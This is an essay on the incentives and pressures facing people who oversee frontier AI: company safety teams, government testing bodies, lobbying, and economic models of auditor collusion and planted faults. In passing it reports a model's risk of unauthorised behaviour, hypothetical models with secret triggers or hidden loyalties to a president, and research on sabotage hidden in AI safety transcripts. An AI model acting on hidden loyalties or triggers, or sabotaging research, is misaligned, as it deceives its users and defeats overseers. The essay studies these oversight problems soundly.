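In late September OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

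These decisions are good evidence that safety concerns can prevail at OpenAI even when acting on them is expensive. But they came after an embarrassing break-in, and a second one could have cost the company far more than a delay. An executive who cared only about profit might therefore have paused too. Pausing training may also free computing power, which OpenAI badly needed for its customers in September.

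The company's researchers had bargaining power as well. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of an industry-wide pause after employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and also pointed to how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one. Companies compete hard for such researchers, so the threat that they will leave constrains executives, even if each resignation weakens the team.

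The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these examples because OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns before releasing the model. But it announced the delay the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump about the industry's accountability. A harder test would be a flaw that only the safety team knew about, in a year with little public scrutiny of AI, when a rival was about to launch. Outsiders probably wouldn't learn what the company did.

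### Rules that the company can rewrite

Internal overseers mostly check models against rules that their employer wrote. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework removed that category and lets the company release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

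The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching a competitor, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them.

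The same revision removed persuasion from the list of severe risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Because their employers disagreed, two safety teams looking at similar models could have different duties.

A fixed limit gives an internal overseer a rule to cite when her bosses want to launch. Replacing it with a judgment may be sensible if the limit was crude, but then it matters more that the people judging are independent, and at OpenAI the chief executive appoints them.

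Anthropic has also dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, Time reported in February 2026. An Anthropic researcher who wants to halt a training run can no longer cite that promise. The company argued that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published that October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing to go public that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

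OpenAI moved the other way in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began rewriting its framework in August. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, as "aspirational".

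Safety staff have some say in such changes. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, the Safety Advisory Group and the heads of safety can propose revisions, as can the general counsel and other executives. The legal department runs the process, and a board committee sees important changes. OpenAI publishes those changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so the public may not learn that a rule has been weakened until after the change.

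### Who can remove the overseer?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid or punish their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

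If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

The company can still fire her, though, and she would then have to sue. These provisions do not cover what she tells a journalist or an outside evaluator. Anonymity may not help much if only four people ran the test. SB 53 makes speaking up less risky, but she still has a financial reason to stay quiet, because a lawsuit could not recover the $100,000 that her shares lost.

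A company can also weaken its overseers without punishing any individual, by giving a team less computing power or closing it down. OpenAI closed Leike's team, and later closed Brundage's when he left. An employee would find it hard to prove that a reorganisation was retaliation.

Board committees have more formal power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves its safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025), and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The committee's members are directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, so the chief executive cannot simply dismiss them. But the committee depends largely on executives for information.

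Going straight to the board can be risky for staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, said the company had given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

Formal power can also fail when a board uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him lost their seats. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. Many of them also trusted Altman and thought the board had explained itself badly, so money may not have been the deciding reason. Whatever their motive, the directors could not oversee the company when most of its staff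 were ready to leave.

Anthropic has tried to give the power to appoint directors to people with less interest in its share price. Under its October 2026 filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Trustees would therefore not lose money on shares of their own if a delay lowered the share price.

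The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal financial interest, although they may still care how much their gifts are worth.

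The trust's power has no end date, but shareholders can amend it. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". So for now, founders and employees who own a lot of Anthropic's stock can overrule trustees, who are barred from holding any. The founders lose their special vote once the company that holds their share has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, and the trust would then have more control.

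Even fully independent trustees would be several steps removed from the safety staff. The trustees elect directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and executives decide who tests the next model and how much computing power the testers get.

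## What pressures do government AI overseers face?

Officials who test AI models for a government work for politicians, not developers, and don't depend on fees or donations. Politicians set the officials' budgets, choose their directors and can stop them from publishing. A politician may want the AI industry to grow, be in a dispute with one company, or want control of another department's work. Government overseers can therefore give way to their political superiors as well as to industry. In the United States in 2026, the political pressure has been easier to see.

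### Four days in charge

The main US testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an expert costs $400,000 a year, hiring 25 would use the whole budget and leave nothing for computers.

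In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started work as director on a Monday and was out by Thursday. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which anonymous sources said that the White House had pushed him out and that officials were concerned he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting the administration for months. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying it had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

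His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November there was still no permanent director, and the head of CAISI's parent institute was filling in.

Keeping a developer's former employees away from assessments of its models would be ordinary good practice. But that rule would apply to every developer, and Burns had worked at OpenAI too. If the anonymous accounts are right, the White House objected to Anthropic in particular. Officials who saw this might decide that a favourable finding about Anthropic could harm their careers. They would then be too harsh on Anthropic and too soft on any developer the White House liked.

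### Closer to the White House

In June, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put a new executive order into effect. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

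In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

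Critics of this arrangement worry that the White House will politicise judgments about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The money would help with recruitment. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told Congress in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", which he said would require resources. But people on short tours would mostly come from the industry and return to it, so they would have a reason to be lenient, like the patent examiners who favoured their future employers.

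If CAISSI's funding depends on the White House's goodwill, its staff also have a reason to avoid findings that the White House would dislike. Multi-year funding from Congress would reduce this risk. A House bill would at least write the centre into law.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the president's allies at the America First Policy Institute, recommends giving CAISSI more funding, authority to carry out the administration's AI priorities, and protection from political turnover. The last two aims conflict as soon as a new president has different priorities.

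### Why did the reports stop?

The official reason was security. According to The Wall Street Journal, the order came amid fears that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report could show attackers which model to use for which kind of attack.

Members of both parties still objected. In a June letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISSI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked why CAISSI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to publish them "as appropriate".

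Security only partly explains the halt. In July, after the order to stop, CAISSI and its British counterpart published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So CAISSI could still publish on hacking, the most sensitive subject, while its findings on propaganda, which would hardly help an attacker, had stopped appearing. The administration could reply that the report revealed little because anyone can download and test Kimi K3, but that doesn't explain why the propaganda findings were no longer published.

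CAISSI still publishes work on methods. In November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases what people can do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Another possible explanation is that some officials wanted more control. Classified testing moves control from the Commerce Department to other officials, and The Wall Street Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary. Officials who want a larger role can sincerely believe that they would do the job better. Outsiders cannot tell whether security, industry or the desire for control mattered most, but classified testing leaves the public with fewer findings in any case.

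The rules for testing are secret too. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents because it feared the framework could hide political manipulation of the models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

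### Testers in London and Brussels

The UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office do similar work under different conditions:

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Comes from the European Commission's budget |
| Power over developers | None, since testing is voluntary | None, since testing is voluntary | Can demand information and fine developers |
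| Publication | Methods and a few results | Methods and results for named models | Must protect trade secrets |

The British institute has kept publishing. In October it published technical guidance on gaps in how people evaluate frontier models (Daws, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, 2026). On 2 December it announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest cybersecurity test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research (AFP, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). So a government tester can tell the public that an American model is good at hacking without publishing instructions for attackers.

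British testers have political superiors too. The institute belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. In February 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. Ministers can influence an institute's work by narrowing what it tests, even if they don't interfere with its results.

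The institute also hires from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large AI models. Because the institute has no legal right to test a model before release, it depends on developers' goodwill, as METR does.

The AI Office is in a stronger position. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. Because the office can insist on access, a developer can't use it as an inducement in the same way.

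The office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official rather than a recruit from a developer. But the office is part of the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow. In November 2025, after companies and the US government complained about its digital rules, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Companies and politicians have more reason to influence an agency when it has more power.

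### Who would look for a model that favours the president?

Dillingham and colleagues worry about AI models biased in favour of the politicians who oversee them, which is a separate concern from politicians suppressing findings about developers. A developer could train a model to favour one ideology, to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, or to advance a particular person's interests whenever it can. Officials across the US government now use the same few models for research, memos and military intelligence, so even a slight bias could matter.

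They expect the executive branch to look hard for models that favour a developer or a foreign government, but argue that it has no incentive to look for models that favour the executive itself. The executive also has great power over the developers, and every institution now able to evaluate models for the government is part of it.

The claim about power is the best supported. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers worth up to $200 million each, and the Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the government imposed export controls in June 2026 that led Anthropic to take models offline entirely. The White House cited security, saying that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been able to use Mythos. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained that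 Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences".

Dillingham and colleagues add that a president may not need to threaten anyone, because a developer could bias its model in the president's favor without being asked if it expects that to win contracts. They think presidents of either party would be tempted, and they point out that the Biden administration pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation.

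The government's power does not guarantee that developers will obey it, though. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk in response. Dillingham and colleagues also present no evidence that any developer has built a model with a secret loyalty to a president.

Dillingham and colleagues' claim that only the executive branch can do this testing is getting weaker, since Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedding outside evaluators. How much those evaluators can see will matter. In an experiment the paper describes, auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data, and a team that could only ask the model questions failed. The paper also suggests that independent researchers start testing the commercial models that officials use, but researchers who can only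 ask questions might catch an obvious political slant and miss a secret trigger.

Some people in the executive branch have an incentive to look for models with hidden loyalties, so the claim that the executive has no such incentive is too strong. A new president would want to expose a model that favoured the last one, and generals have good reason to fear a model loyal to a single official. A model that favoured whoever was president would be harder to catch, since each new president would benefit from it. A tester might still look for one out of duty, but she would have to report it to the people it helped, and she might fear losing her job as quickly as Burns lost his.

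### How companies influence AI policy

Politicians and officials also hear constantly from the industry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and other civil society groups. Most were in the United States, with a few in Europe. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy. These came up most often:

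| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts or publicising flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
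| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the coverage that policymakers see |

The numbers reflect what these experts noticed, and a channel that many of them mentioned may not have changed any policy. The interviewers also gave the experts a list of channels to consider, and did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts did not think US AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

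Agenda-setting may be the most dangerous item on the list for a testing body. If a developer persuades officials to measure safety with an easy test, even an honest tester will report that the developer's model passed. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than officials do.

The industry has also been spending more on lobbying. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all subjects.

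Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025, enough to fund CAISSI for more than 12 years. The group opposes strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored such a law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A politician who supervises AI testers can therefore gain or lose a lot of campaign money by taking a side.

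### The public choice case against AI regulation

If officials are as self-interested as everyone else, perhaps they should not regulate AI at all. The policy analyst Dean Ball made a version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, which would have created a state agency to guard against catastrophes from the most expensive models.

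Ball imagines working at the agency that would enforce the bill. The FBI and state prosecutors will handle most catastrophes, and if none happen, the agency has little to do and needs to show that it is useful. Parents then start teaching their children with AI, schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to the legislators who control the agency's budget. The agency has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use, and the bill's safety standard is vague enough for it to find fault with them. It does so, and the legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

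This story is plausible because nobody in it has to be corrupt. The pressure resembles the blame that makes drug officials over-cautious, except that it comes from people whose jobs AI threatens. But those unions could also pressure a state's education department, so having no AI agency would not protect the parents. One of Ball's readers replied that modest rules now could prevent worse ones later, because politicians will panic after a scandal and write broader rules.

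Ball's argument also applies mainly to agencies that can punish developers. The EU's AI Office can fine developers or block a release, while CAISI can't, so the AI Office is the better place to look for the drift he predicts.

Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments have strong incentives to think short-term, compete militarily and favour well-organised groups. They regulated civilian nuclear power so tightly that it stagnated, but raced to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to do the same with AI, slowing its useful applications while speeding up its military ones.

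Tabarrok also doubts that sincere advocates can control the laws they inspire. In the 1970s, the US environmental movement won sweeping laws that now obstruct clean energy. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. When Sam Altman testified to Congress in 2023, a senator quoted his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs.

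The replies to Tabarrok mostly accept his low opinion of governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that people who want AI regulation know how often it goes wrong, but think the alternative is worse. Another commenter asked why anyone would trust companies with long-term risks when they care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future because it affects the price they can get when they sell, which is why a farmer about to retire still looks after his soil.

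The prospect of a lower sale price discourages a farmer from damaging his own land. But if his pesticides were poisoning a neighbour's well, the farm's price would not fall unless a court made its owner pay. Similarly, the worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer. Tabarrok admits that companies' incentives are badly wrong in places, but asks for a reason to think governments would improve them. That is a fair demand, and it is easier to meet for a government that requires developers to publish what their models can do than for one that controls AI development. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal is a reporting rule of this kind. He also thought the more popular idea of requiring evaluations and safeguards ran a high risk of regulatory capture, and says his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

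### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that two groups gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without legal competitors. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers. It argues that these developers use the advocates' sincere fears to win rules that hurt smaller rivals.

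Compliance costs can work this way. If following a rule costs $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%. The two groups can also overlap. Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, brought in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He and those staff had ties to a non-profit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. People who feared AI might have backed those policies anyway, but Yandle's theory can hold even if everyone is sincere.

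The theory fits the actual proposals less well. SB 1047 covered only new models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the start-up in the example would have paid nothing. Large companies have also spent a lot fighting regulation, which is odd if they expect it to protect them. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, only three people raised the idea that companies use AI policy against competitors, and one of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions. Most interviewees feared that the industry would get weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues also note that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

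R Street would instead rely on competing private organisations that certify AI systems and lose business if their certifications prove unreliable. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model. But S&P's ratings rose after it began charging the companies it rated, so competition for customers doesn't reliably produce honest ratings.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) starts from the same cynical view of politics but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Policymakers need time to learn which rules would work, but the industry gains political power as it grows, so they may no longer be able to act once they know. He therefore suggests giving authority to an independent agency early, or preventing companies from combining the money, jobs and popularity that make an industry powerful. The rival donations from Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future suggest that AI companies are at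 least not politically united.

Callander cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an agency that should have existed sooner. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and tried to shield it from politics. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 its new acting director told the staff to stop almost all their work.

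## Can self-interested overseers be made to report honestly?

Shielding an agency from politicians, as Congress tried to do with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, doesn't determine how its staff will use their independence. Economists who study corruption start by assuming that an overseer will keep quiet for anyone who offers her enough, then look for rewards, penalties and checks that would make the offer not worth making.

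### An auditor who could sell her silence

Much of this work goes back to Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; revised version published 1986). A principal wants to know how well an agent is working but can't inspect the work, so he hires a supervisor. In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of the pieces a worker has made, and can report fewer faulty ones than she found. In AI oversight, the principal could be a licensing body, the supervisor an auditor and the agent a developer.

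If the engineer and the worker can't make side deals, the principal can pay her a fixed wage. She gains nothing by lying, so he learns everything she knows and pays only her wage. But if they can make side deals, the worker can bribe her with part of what a clean report saves him. In the simplest version of the model, where her report is the principal's only way to learn the quality of the pieces, the engineer becomes useless and the principal would do better not to hire her.

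Tirole expected most side payments to take forms other than cash and to be easier to arrange in long relationships. He thought this helped explain why organisations bring in outside consultants, move civil servants around, and rely on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion.

The supervisor becomes useful again if the principal has some chance of learning the truth without her. Suppose an auditor has found a fault, and the licensing body sometimes orders a back-check. Whether she reports the fault depends on five quantities:

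- *G* is what the developer gains if the fault stays hidden.
- *k* is the share of *G* that can reach the auditor as a side payment.
- *R* is her reward for a confirmed finding.
- *b* is the chance that a back-check exposes her if she conceals the fault.
- *F* is the penalty she then pays.

The developer would give up as much as *G* to hide the fault, but only part of that can reach her. A job offer, for example, may cost the developer more than it is worth to her. The most she can gain by concealing the fault is therefore *kG*, less an expected penalty of *bF*. If she reports it, she gets *R*. She does at least as well by reporting when

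R + bF ≥ kG

If *G* is $10 million and *k* is 0.5, the developer can offer her up to $5 million. With a reward of $1 million and a penalty of $20 million, *b* must be at least 20% for her to report the fault, which is also the share of readings that engineers rechecked in Gujarat. If rotating auditors and restricting their future jobs cut *k* to 0.2, the developer can offer only $2 million, and a *b* of 5% is enough. If *k* fell to 0.1, she would report the fault even without back-checks.

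This auditor has no conscience. If hiding a fault would trouble her as much as losing *C* dollars, the condition becomes

R + bF + C ≥ kG

With a *C* of $4 million, she would report the fault even if *k* were 0.5 and nobody ever checked her work. Disagreements about behavioral symmetry are partly about how large *C* usually is. A designer who doesn't know can set *C* to zero and calculate what the safeguards would cost. If being distrusted weakens an overseer's conscience, *C* falls as *b* rises, so back-checks achieve less than the formula implies.

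### Why not just pay for faults?

Raising *R* to $5 million would also make the auditor report, even without back-checks, but it would give her a strong reason to report faults that don't exist. If a review exposes an invented fault half the time, she is as likely to collect *R* as to pay a penalty, so the penalty has to be at least as large as *R* to deter her. A small firm might be able to pay a $1 million penalty but not a $5 million one.

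An auditor who can make a convincing false report can also demand money for not making it. In an appendix to *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) point out that this weakens the incentive to behave well, because innocent people pay too. Suppose a developer loses $10 million when an auditor exposes an unsafe model, but a developer with a safe model expects to pay $3 million to avoid a false report. Making the model safe then saves only $7 million.

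Paying overseers for the faults they find can fail even if every report is true. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good testing methods. Those that invest catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the others never do. Companies can see whether their auditor has invested before they decide whether to cut corners on safety.

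If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, good auditors earn nothing, because the companies they check operate safely. Auditors then stop investing in their audits, companies go back to cutting corners on safety, and the market stays in that state even if the bounty is larger.

Bova and colleagues would instead pay every auditor and take the money back from any who miss unsafe behaviour, so a good auditor keeps her pay when her clients behave safely. In the model, good testing costs one unit more than bad testing, so the payment must exceed one unit. Some auditors still become complacent once companies are behaving well. If the payment is too large, auditors slow companies down even when the risks are low.

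This scheme depends on someone discovering what the auditors missed. Bova and colleagues say that the government would have to monitor AI companies independently, and in their model it discovers every miss. If it discovered only one in five, the payment would have to exceed five units for a bad auditor to lose as much on average as it would if every miss were discovered. The scheme also worked less well when they reduced the number of AI companies in the model to about ten, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

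### Planting a fault

An auditor can also fail by not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying a supervisor to misreport her findings from paying her to stop monitoring. If she stops monitoring, there is no hidden finding for a back-check to uncover. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this second kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost, but testing a frontier model is often expensive.

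*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he will report whichever result earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

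In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Governments already use staged tests to check on their own inspectors and police. American airport security managers add images of bombs to X-ray screens to see whether inspectors notice. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test patrols, and police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near their own officers.

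Suppose a public fund plants a fault in 5% of AI audits, and a proper inspection costs the auditor $50,000. If she always reports "no fault" without looking, she misses the reward in only 5% of audits. Inspecting therefore earns her an extra 5% of the reward on average, so the reward must be at least $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million, to cover the cost of inspecting.

She must also pay a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise she could report a fault every time and collect the reward whenever there happened to be one. A false alarm is possible in the other 95% of audits, so the penalty must be at least $50,000 / 0.95, or about $52,600. At exactly these figures, all three strategies leave her equally well off:

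| Strategy | Average reward | Average penalty | Inspection cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and tell the truth | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Always report a fault | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Always report no fault | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A slightly larger reward and penalty make inspection the best choice. The fund pays $1 million in only one audit out of 20, an average of $50,000 per audit. If a law capped rewards at $200,000, the fund would have to plant faults in a quarter of audits.

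Planted faults are harder to use in AI than in a restaurant. Rahman's owner knows the right answer every night, but an AI model has real faults that nobody planted. An auditor who reported one would seem to have raised a false alarm. The fund should therefore penalise her only if a review shows that she was wrong, so it also needs reliable back-checks.

The auditor may also miss a planted fault despite working hard. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors struggled, even with help from AI, to find sabotage that researchers had planted in records of AI safety experiments. If a diligent auditor would find only half of the planted faults, the reward has to double to $2 million.

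Collusion is the most serious difficulty. If the fund needs the developer's help to plant a fault, the developer can tell the auditor where it is. The auditor can then report it, collect $1 million, and keep quiet about a real fault in return for a side payment. Rahman admits that his basic contract has this weakness, though he thinks some versions with more than one worker could overcome it. The fund could reduce the risk by planting faults in material the developer has already handed over, such as a copy of its test records. Even then, finding planted faults would show that an auditor is diligent, but not that she would report a real fault her client wanted to hide.

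### Keeping the developer guessing

A developer can more easily work out how large a bribe to offer an auditor if it knows what the auditor stands to lose. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest giving monitors different incentives and keeping those incentives secret.

In one model, a monitor loses her wage if the principal catches her making a false report. Suppose a developer gains $1 million from misconduct, and the principal catches 20% of false reports. The developer would pay any bribe below $1 million, so to deter the monitor from accepting one, her expected loss from lying must be at least $1 million. Since she has a 20% chance of losing her wage, it must be at least $5 million.

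Now suppose the developer loses $2 million if a monitor reports it. The principal pays half of the monitors $5 million and the other half nothing, and the developer can't tell which is which. A tiny bribe silences the unpaid monitors, but the paid ones still report the developer, which costs it $1 million on average and wipes out its gain. A $1 million bribe silences all the monitors but costs the developer just as much. Misconduct therefore doesn't pay, although the average wage is only $2.5 million. The best possible spread of wages lowers that average to about $1.5 million.

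In practice, these sums would be bonuses on top of ordinary pay, since nobody would work for nothing. Police in New York once used a simpler version of the idea in Operation Ampscam, when officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors who knew about such operations would have had to consider that any inspector might be an undercover officer.

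The method fails if monitors can prove to a developer what they earn. Pay may be hard to keep secret in AI, where evaluators and developers' staff often know each other. Monitors also differ in how much taking a bribe would trouble them, and developers can't see this either. Ortner and Chassang show that adding secret differences in pay can then help or backfire, depending on how conscience varies among monitors.

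Honest overseers can therefore protect the public even when other overseers are dishonest. In the example, if half of all auditors would refuse any bribe and report the developer, the developer would have nothing to gain from misconduct, even if the other half would stay quiet for a tiny bribe. But this works only if the developer can't tell which auditors are honest, and a developer that can choose its auditor will try to find out.

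It is also hard to tell whether such a policy is working, because a rise in reported faults could mean either that developers are behaving worse or that auditors are being more honest. Ortner and Chassang suggest changing the incentives of a few randomly chosen monitors and comparing their reports before anyone has had time to adjust their behaviour. If the new incentives lead to more reports, a small move towards them should reduce misconduct. But with only a few dozen AI audits a year, the comparison could take a long time.

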